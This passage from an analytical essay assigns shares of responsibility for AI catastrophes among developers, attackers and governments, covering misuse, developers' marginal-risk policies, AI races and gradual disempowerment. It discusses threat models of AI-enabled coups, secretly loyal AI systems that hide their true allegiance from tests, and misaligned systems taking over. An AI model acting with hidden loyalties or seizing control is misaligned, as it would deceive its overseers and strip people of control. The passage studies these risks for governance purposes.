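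The state group used only Anthropic's model for the spying, so Chockler and Halpern would treat Anthropic like the one marksman in their firing squad with live bullets. But such a well-funded group could probably have used a competitor's coding agent, perhaps with a little less success, so Anthropic's but-for contribution may have been small. Both judgments can be right, because explaining the attack requires knowing which model the group used, while preventing the next one requires knowing how many models would have worked.

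Counting traced incidents would assign the most responsibility to the companies that monitor most carefully. Anthropic found this campaign because it ran the model on its own systems and looked for abuse. A developer that doesn't look will find nothing, and no developer can observe how people use a model after downloading it. The account of the campaign, including the estimate of how much the AI did, also comes largely from Anthropic.

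### How quickly the number of capable models grows

These shares depend heavily on the number of capable models, which could grow within months. On Epoch AI's figures, the second company was about five weeks behind the first in July 2026, and open-weight models were about four months behind. If the same gaps hold for a dangerous capability, the first developer to reach it has a 50 per cent share of the responsibility for any attack in the first five weeks. Its share for later attacks falls to 17 per cent once the second company has the capability, and to 8 per cent once an open-weight model does.

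If an attack is equally likely at every point in the first year, the first developer's average share is about 14 per cent, the second's 10 per cent and the open-weight developer's 6 per cent, and the user bears the rest. For cyberattacks, this probably understates the first developer's share, because the early months, before defenders have found and fixed the flaws, are likely to be the most dangerous.

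The real sequence could differ for two reasons. General benchmark scores are a rough guide to whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, and *n* should count the models an attacker can get help from, which may be fewer than the models with the underlying ability. A company can keep its most dangerous capabilities behind safeguards for as long as it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, anybody with suitable hardware can retrain the model to remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which says that testers should try such retraining if the company intends to release the weights. So *n* may rise slowly at first, but it can never return to zero after an open-weight model passes the threshold.

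### The marginal-risk argument

Developers often argue for dispersing responsibility by appealing to marginal risk. They say a developer is responsible only for the risk its model adds to what existing models already create. If a free model already gives an attacker as much help as a new one would, they argue, releasing the new one adds no risk, and withholding it would deprive doctors and researchers of a useful tool without protecting anyone.

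This is the correct answer to a but-for question, but when every developer gives it, some of the risk is assigned to nobody. Suppose four models would each give an attacker an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The total risk is 34.4 per cent. Any three of the models create a risk of 27.1 per cent, so each developer can say that it adds only 7.3 points. Those four shares sum to 29.2 points, which leaves 5.2 points that no developer answers for. If the models are instead perfect substitutes, so that the attacker succeeds with all of them or with none, the total risk is 10 per cent and each developer adds zero. No developer then answers for any of the risk, although it would vanish if all four stopped. The Shapley value, counting only developers, assigns each of them 2.5 points in this case.

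The argument also allows the total risk to rise gradually. Suppose each of the four companies may weaken its safeguards whenever this adds no more than half a point to the existing risk. If each adds the full half point once a quarter, the total rises by eight points in a year, although no company has made a large change. Each can count the others' earlier increases as part of the existing risk.

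Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals' conduct is really fixed. It probably is for a small company that releases a model a year behind the best open one. It is less likely to be fixed for a leading developer, whose rivals watch what it does and can cite its release to justify their own. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's risks may be unavoidable for one company acting alone, but a government that can regulate all the companies can avoid them, and so can the companies themselves if they reach an agreement and keep to it.

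### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies treat rivals

OpenAI added a version of the marginal-risk argument to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

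The last condition prevents the worst outcome. If every company followed the same rule, each could lower its standards towards those of the least careful developer but never below them, and the decline would stop unless that developer became even less careful. But the least careful developer would still set the level for everyone. Under a less conspicuous provision, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for a new model are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so rivals' conduct can count in OpenAI's favour without any public acknowledgement.

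Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be removed.

Anthropic later moved in the same direction, from a promise that applied whatever its rivals did to one that depends on what they do. In March 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the protections each required, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional promise.

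Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

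The new policy restricts how Anthropic can use the marginal-risk argument. When the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules make the use of the argument visible, but the people who approve it still work within or alongside the company that benefits from it.

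Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Given how close Anthropic and OpenAI were in July 2026, these conditions may rarely hold for long. The promise also has little to do with most misuse, because "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research.

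For misuse, the table of planned protections matters more. Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing safeguards against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-class specialists, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as the existing ones, over a wider range of uses. But it recommends that the industry go further and make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed, including those who try to steal the model's weights. The larger the gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation, the more its position relies on what other companies do.

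thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The events of late 2026 are less discouraging than that. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that company described pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its own standards.

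So both companies have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. Neither was obliged to, and OpenAI has complained of the competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites its pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind, but its proposal leaves open who would enforce them. If the standards worked, they would also weaken the marginal-risk argument, since no company could point to a less careful rival.

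### When misuse concentrates responsibility

Even when many companies build AI, a particular attack may depend on one of them. The simplest case is a model that crosses a dangerous threshold before any other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses this label to mean that a suitably equipped Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction. If no other available model could do this, *n* was 1, and OpenAI would have shared responsibility equally with anyone who used Astra for an attack. If only developers counted, it would have borne all of it. A company in this position cannot use the marginal-risk argument, because there are no existing models for it to cite. However, OpenAI assigned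 the label itself, and the label does not show whether a rival already had a comparable model.

Responsibility also concentrates when one developer's safeguards are much weaker than the others'. Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models. Three come from developers with good safeguards, and each gives the attacker a 1 per cent chance of getting the necessary help. The fourth comes from a careless developer and gives a 20 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 22.4 per cent. The attacker's Shapley value is 50 per cent of this, the careless developer's is 44 per cent and each careful developer's is 2 per cent. Withdrawing the careless developer's model would reduce the risk to 3 per cent, while withdrawing a careful developer's model would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

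The earlier result of 5 per cent each assumed that all four models would certainly help, which is a poor description of companies that spend heavily on safeguards. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. If he is right, developers have more responsibility for misuse than the simple calculation gives them, and those with the worst safeguards have much more. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model could easily be the careless developer in the example, however good the safeguards it shipped.

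Responsibility is most concentrated when the attacker works for the developer. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. According to Forethought, which published the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

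Their first risk factor is an AI workforce loyal only to the people at the top. A traditional coup depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If a coup needs ten people and would fail if any one of them refused, each has a Shapley value of one tenth. If AI systems do the work of nine of them, the tenth bears the whole responsibility, and nobody else can stop the coup by refusing.

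The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users or a government but actually serves someone else, and tests may not detect this. From outside, the result could look the same as a takeover by a misaligned system. Investigators who could not find the hidden instructions might blame careless training for what was one person's deliberate plan.

The third is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The developer's share was small in the case of terrorism because there were alternatives to its system, and exclusive access removes them. If the head of an AI company uses a system with such capabilities to seize power, the user and the developer are on the same side, and it would make no sense to count rival companies. If a head of state seizes power with one company's system, and no other system would work, the ruler and the company each have a Shapley value of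 50 per cent.

Anthropic's current policy addresses insiders mainly through a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, companies will probably need controls that prevent even their chief executive from getting around the rules on use. Its own plan at that point includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Its existing security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it excluded in May 2025 on the grounds that they made little difference to the risks in question at the time.

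Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter who had to corrupt all four of a government's suppliers would fail if any one of them refused. The plotter and the four suppliers would each have a Shapley value of 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the plotter and 5 per cent for each supplier when corrupting any one supplier is enough.

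Spreading capable AI systems more widely does add risk, since each new holder is another possible source of help for a terrorist or a thief. Martin notes a similar conflict between guarding against rogue actors and keeping the surveillance this requires from growing into something worse. Wider access to advanced AI would make a coup harder for insiders and reduce each developer's share of responsibility for an outside attack, but it might also make such an attack more likely.

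## Races and gradual loss of control: the case for shared responsibility

AI could also cause a catastrophe even if no user is malicious and every system does what its developer and owner want. Companies and governments might hand work and decisions to AI systems a little at a time, each because its competitors were doing the same, until people could no longer change the direction of their own economies and states. The harm would come from many decisions that each seemed reasonable, which is the basis for sharing responsibility among everyone who took part.

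### How competition could take control away from people

Critch and Russell describe the mechanism most fully in their story of the production web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and rival software companies use it to build "management assistants". Managers find that the assistants can run their staff directly. Another version of the algorithm writes software, including upgrades to the assistants. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Some companies keep human workers but cannot match their competitors' prices, and eventually almost every company automates or closes. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another.

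For a while, most people benefit. Goods get cheaper, and some of those who lose their jobs receive enough to retire on. But auditors can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for food and water and cannot shut them down.

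In Critch and Russell's story, the technology first spreads because it helps its users. Competition then pushes companies to give up human control, because automation speeds up internal work and other automated companies prefer fast partners. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Once the automated companies can supply one another, they have no commercial reason to protect human welfare. The researchers who published the algorithm, the software vendors, the companies that bought the software and the regulators who could not keep up all contributed, and none of them could have prevented the outcome alone. Critch and Russell wrote the story to show that such an outcome is possible, and it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is. Their best real comparison is the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very hard to shut down or regulate, partly because oil companies interfere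 with regulation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It claims that institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. In its view, the second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed human labour. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of demand. If AI replaced most labour, companies would no longer need most of their workers, who would lose the income that gives them influence as customers.

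States could change in the same way. Governments that depend on oil revenue, called rentier states, need little from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a government that depends on taxes from AI companies. If it had also automated its police and army, it would have less to fear from protest, and there would be no soldiers or officials to refuse an order.

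They expect competition to drive both changes. A company that keeps strict human oversight makes decisions more slowly than one without it, and a state that relies on people for its defence falls behind rivals that rely on machines. Remedies in one area can also weaken another. For example, if a government shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens depend on the state when it no longer needs them.

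Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and they think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, a developer could fully solve the alignment problem and still contribute to a catastrophe.

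The argument depends on some large assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed most people, those people would keep the implicit protection that comes from being needed. The argument also assumes that people would lose their political power before they used it to defend their economic power. No past case tests this, since no state has ever been able to do without its people.

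### Collapse after many small harms

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario need not include any sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route that does end suddenly. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the act of a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

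Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers already study each of these as an ordinary social harm, but Kasirzadeh argues that they could reinforce one another through the economy, politics and the military, as many small emissions add up to climate change.

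After such a collapse, people would probably look first at whoever caused the triggering event. The Shapley value corrects this by giving equally damaging disruptions equal shares of responsibility, even if one came ten years before the other. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes a lot of crime, so some of the responsibility would belong to people who intended harm.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Employers and governments are better placed to do that than the companies that train the models.

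### Five developers in a race

To see how the measures of causal contribution treat a race, suppose five developers each decide whether to race, building and releasing systems as fast as possible with little testing. A catastrophe follows if at least three of them race, and in this example all five do.

The but-for test gives each developer 0, because the other four would still cause the catastrophe if it stopped. The degree of responsibility is 1/3, because two others would have to stop before the outcome depended on the developer in question (*k* = 2). The Shapley value is 1/5, since the third developer to join triggers the catastrophe and all five are equally likely to be third.

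| Developers racing | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

When a fourth developer joins a race among three, the but-for contribution of each of the original three falls from 1 to 0, even though their behavior has not changed.

A different drawback of the Shapley value is that a developer can reduce its share of responsibility to zero without making anyone safer. If one of five racing developers withdraws, its share falls from 1/5 to 0 and each remaining developer's rises to 1/4, but the catastrophe still happens. At least three of the five must withdraw to prevent it, so the main value of withdrawing early is that others might follow.

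Equal shares also assume that every company adds equally to the race, which is unlikely if the others are trying to keep up with a leader. Suppose there are four followers and the leader counts double, so that the leader and any one follower are enough to cause the catastrophe, but without the leader it takes three followers. The leader's Shapley value is then 40 per cent and each follower's is 15 per cent.

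Whether leaders have this effect is disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company is in a "race to the top", showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. As evidence, he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example also draws others into that race, and that it could set the same example from second place. Both effects could be real, in which case a leader's share depends on which is stronger.

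Governments change the shares much more than differences between developers do.

| Actors counted | Each developer | Each government |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers only | 20% | not counted |
| Also one government that could have stopped the race alone | 10% | 50% |
| Also two governments that would both have had to act | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A government that could have ended the race alone has half the responsibility, because its inaction was as necessary as all the racing combined. If ending the race would have required a second government to act too, each government has a seventh of the responsibility, the same as a developer. These figures assume that government action would certainly have succeeded. A government less likely to succeed would have a smaller share.

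### Blame for what the group could have prevented

Friedenberg and Halpern use their example of a hundred fishermen to explain why individual blame gives an odd result in these cases. An individual's blame depends on how much they believed acting differently would have reduced the probability of the harm, and it is lower if acting differently would have required a sacrifice. Each fisherman believed that at least ten others would overfish anyway, so each has a degree of blame near zero. That belief was correct, so they can't be faulted for holding it.

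Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. In simplified form, the blame of a group is

$$\text{group blame}=\delta\times\frac{N-c}{N},$$

where δ is the fall in probability that the group could have achieved by coordinating, *c* is the extra cost of doing so, and *N* sets how heavily that cost counts. The group's blame is the highest figure that any feasible alternative gives.

Suppose the five developers could have cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points by all agreeing to slow down. If the difficulty of agreeing justifies a 20 per cent discount, the group's blame is 8 points, or 1.6 for each developer. If agreeing was hard enough to justify an 80 per cent discount, the group's blame is 2 points, or 0.4 each.

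Because the group's blame depends on its best alternative, companies cannot avoid blame by arguing that the most ambitious agreement would have been difficult. Suppose that, in the second case, they could also have reported dangerous incidents to one another, which would have cut the risk by 4 points at a discount of only 10 per cent. The group's blame would then be 3.6 points instead of 2.

How much blame a group bears depends heavily on what counts as a cost. Friedenberg and Halpern treat any action the group could feasibly have taken as an option, whether or not its members wanted to take it. Fishermen who could have lobbied for catch limits therefore cannot say they had no option, though the expense of lobbying still reduces their blame. If lost profits count too, a company's blame shrinks as racing becomes more lucrative, which seems perverse. Friedenberg and Halpern allow society to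 use its own view of the costs instead of the company's, which is probably the better choice in a race for profit.

A group's blame and a member's blame can also move in opposite directions. In another of their examples, a seven-member committee votes on a bill that everyone wants to pass, but some members have private reasons to vote against it. One member believes that the committee could have won more votes through social pressure. Given her beliefs, the group's blame for the bill's failure is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. For another member, who thinks social pressure works less well, the group's blame falls to 0.317 while her own rises to 0.079. When a group has no good way of coordinating, a member's decision to change her own vote can matter more. Similarly, a developer that thinks an industry agreement would be ineffective may have more reason to restrain itself.

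Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame by Shapley value because it is the only method that meets their three conditions, one of which is that the individual shares add up to the whole. They acknowledge that the philosopher Cooper would reject this condition. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient is responsible for a particular fraction of it. If a race is like that, a single developer may have no definite share of the blame, though it would still make sense to ask what each developer ought to do.

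### Young's account of shared duties

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined shared responsibility in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), using the example of sweatshop clothing. Shoppers, brands, factory owners and governments all take part in the trade, but most obey the law and few want anyone to suffer. Young still held people liable for identifiable wrongs, but thought liability left out most of what sustains such an industry. She argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a duty to change it, and can fulfil that duty only by acting with others.

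The duty varies between people and organisations. Young named four considerations that affect what each should do: its power over the process, the privilege it gains from the structure, its interest in changing that structure, and its collective ability, meaning how easily it can draw on groups that are already organised.

The companies that train the most capable systems and the governments that can regulate them have far more power than anyone else. Privilege matters because those who benefit from a structure can usually change their behaviour without serious hardship. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing in history, so it can afford a delay more easily than a small company whose survival depends on its next release. The leading developers are also few, and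 their senior staff often know one another, so they have more collective ability than millions of consumers do.

Interest spreads duties further than the other considerations do. People who stand to lose their jobs or influence have the strongest interest in change, and Young thought that even the victims of an injustice share the duty to organise against it. On her account, trade unions and voters have duties concerning an AI race they did nothing to start. The leading developers have mixed interests, since they gain from the race but would also suffer in a catastrophe.

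On Young's account, leading developers and governments therefore have the heaviest duties, even if neither has been shown to be to blame. A developer has a duty to make its own systems safe and to work for rules that bind its rivals. A government's duties would include negotiating with other governments, even if its own causal share is only a seventh.

Young gave no way to weigh her four considerations against one another, so her account cannot assign percentages of responsibility or settle a dispute between two powerful actors about who should move first. The account also fits an AI race less well than the clothing trade, because the race has only a handful of main participants, and their leaders have publicly described the danger. Ordinary liability may suit those participants better than it suits a shopper.

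Amodei's proposal, as Mowshowitz quotes it, would hold AI companies liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". In a race, where companies all take about the same precautions, a court might find that all of them took reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough without regulation.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

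In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement whose website lists 1,386 signatories. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking for the means to slow down in future, not for an immediate slowdown.

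Shantanu Jain, a signatory from OpenAI, described an incentive much like the fishermen's. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes him as saying that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to accelerate as hard as they can, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress.

The signatories had more power than employees usually have. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning ahead to panicking in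 a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded. Schulman wrote in a comment on his signature that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. On Friedenberg and Halpern's account, that makes coordinating easier, much as a shared language would for the fishermen, so the group deserves more blame if it still does nothing.

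In September, Amodei went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*: companies would admit outside evaluators; democratic governments and the industry would set the pace together; and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

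In November, Pachocki proposed a way of measuring that pace. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he wants the leading developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and not to go past it until they can monitor their models well enough. He did not name a first limit, and the companies would have to trust one another's figures. He also conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score.

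Anthropic has also acted alone. It has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it has imposed a 14-day ban on using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

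His critics doubt it amounts to much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, before the essay appeared. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research inside the company has continued.

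OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Google seems to have changed course least. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run.

The record so far looks much like the five-developer example. The 14-day wait that Anthropic chose for itself is less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose on everyone. A company that thinks restraint is worth more when rivals share it would do this, but so would a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little. By early December the companies had no binding agreement, and Amodei was still asking for a law. Judged by Young's considerations, the signatories with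 the most power used some of it, and those at Google do not appear to have persuaded their employer.

Lawmakers may not need to wait for an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. A slower American industry would give them less to follow, so the article concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and keep its lead. However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it will probably require an international agreement.

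ChinaTalk and Lifland disagree less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk addresses whether the United States would stay ahead and Lifland addresses whether the world would be safe. In the five-developer example, the US government's share is a half if it could stop a dangerous race alone and a seventh if it needs China.

Giving governments this role has its own risk. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI at length but ignores how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also suspects that the leading companies would get to write the rules aimed at them. If a regulator's power were a danger, the people who created the regulator would share responsibility for it.

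### Whether structure is a separate pathway

Competition might cause a catastrophe only by making takeover or misuse more likely. If so, adding a separate structural pathway alongside those two would count some risk twice.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone) treats structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, like studying avalanches by looking at how steep the hiking trails are instead of which hiker might set one off. If structure is only a perspective, the paper argues, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. But it also identifies some cases that are neither accidents nor misuse, including scenarios where competent, well-meaning companies gradually give up control to AI because they would otherwise lose to their competitors. Clarke later wrote in the comments that the categories mostly add confusion, since malice, incompetence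 and incentives are often all involved.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, avoid the problem by putting structural factors in two places. They treat races and coordination failures as amplifiers of every kind of risk, and keep a separate category of systemic risk for harms such as the gradual erosion of human agency. They add that responsibility for systemic risks is so diffuse that traditional ways of holding people accountable are inadequate.

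Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to the older distinction between accidents and misuse. In the comments on his post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he worries that it leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. He also thinks the word "accident" excuses developers too easily, because a known side effect is not an accident. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended the distinction, arguing that newcomers often assume an AI that kills everyone must be following someone's orders, and need a word for cases where the people who switched it on did not intend that.

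This dispute affects how blame is assigned. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested using the scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through recklessness (the person knew of the danger) and negligence (the person should have known) to accident. A company whose chief scientist has signed a warning about the speed of AI progress would find it hard to call a catastrophe an accident, whether or not people call it structural.

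Numbers make the disagreement about causes easier to settle. Suppose that a misaligned system built without a race creates a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, because its developer has time to test it. A race without a misaligned system creates no risk, but the two together create a 10 per cent risk, because the developer cuts its testing short. Removing the misaligned system would remove all of the risk, and removing the race would remove 60 per cent of it, so the two causes seem to account for 160 per cent of the risk. Shapley values, which average what each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes second, sum to the full 10 per cent. The system adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 7. The race adds nothing if it comes first and 6 points if it comes second, an average of 3.

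The disputed figure is the zero risk assigned to a race without a misaligned system. Anyone who thinks that structure matters only through the other pathways must accept that figure. Kulveit and colleagues would reject it because they think people could lose control even if every system did what its designers wanted. If the race alone created a 2 per cent risk and the other figures stayed the same, its Shapley value would rise from 3 points to 4, and the misaligned system's would fall to 6.

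The label also affects the developers' shares. Suppose the misaligned system belongs to one of five racing developers, and all five divide the race's 3 points equally.

| How people classify the catastrophe | Developer of the misaligned system | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10 points | 0 |
| Structural | 2 points | 2 points |
| Both, using Shapley values | 7.6 points | 0.6 points |

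The developer of the misaligned system gets five times as many points if the catastrophe is labelled a takeover as it does if the same catastrophe is labelled the result of a race. It would therefore have good reason to argue for the race label, and its rivals for the takeover label.

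## How likely experts think each pathway is, and why they disagree

A developer's overall share depends on the pathway weights. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate these weights from past cases, and the available figures come from surveys of expert opinion. Most of these surveys asked how likely a particular harm was, so anyone who wants pathway weights has to convert the answers. The conversion method can change the result more than the experts' uncertainty does.

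### The Delphi study's probabilities

The most detailed figures come from the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Between September and November 2025, 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause by September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a pragmatic-mitigations scenario, in which they make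 cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | not given | 9% |
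| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The 17 per cent figure for misalignment follows from the researchers' statement that mitigations would cut it by 8 points, to 9 per cent. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent even with mitigations. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

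Of these risks, misalignment, which includes AI systems that seek power, is closest to the takeover pathway. Weapons and cyberattacks are closest to misuse, and competitive dynamics, meaning races among companies or states, are closest to structural risk.

### Converting the ratings into weights

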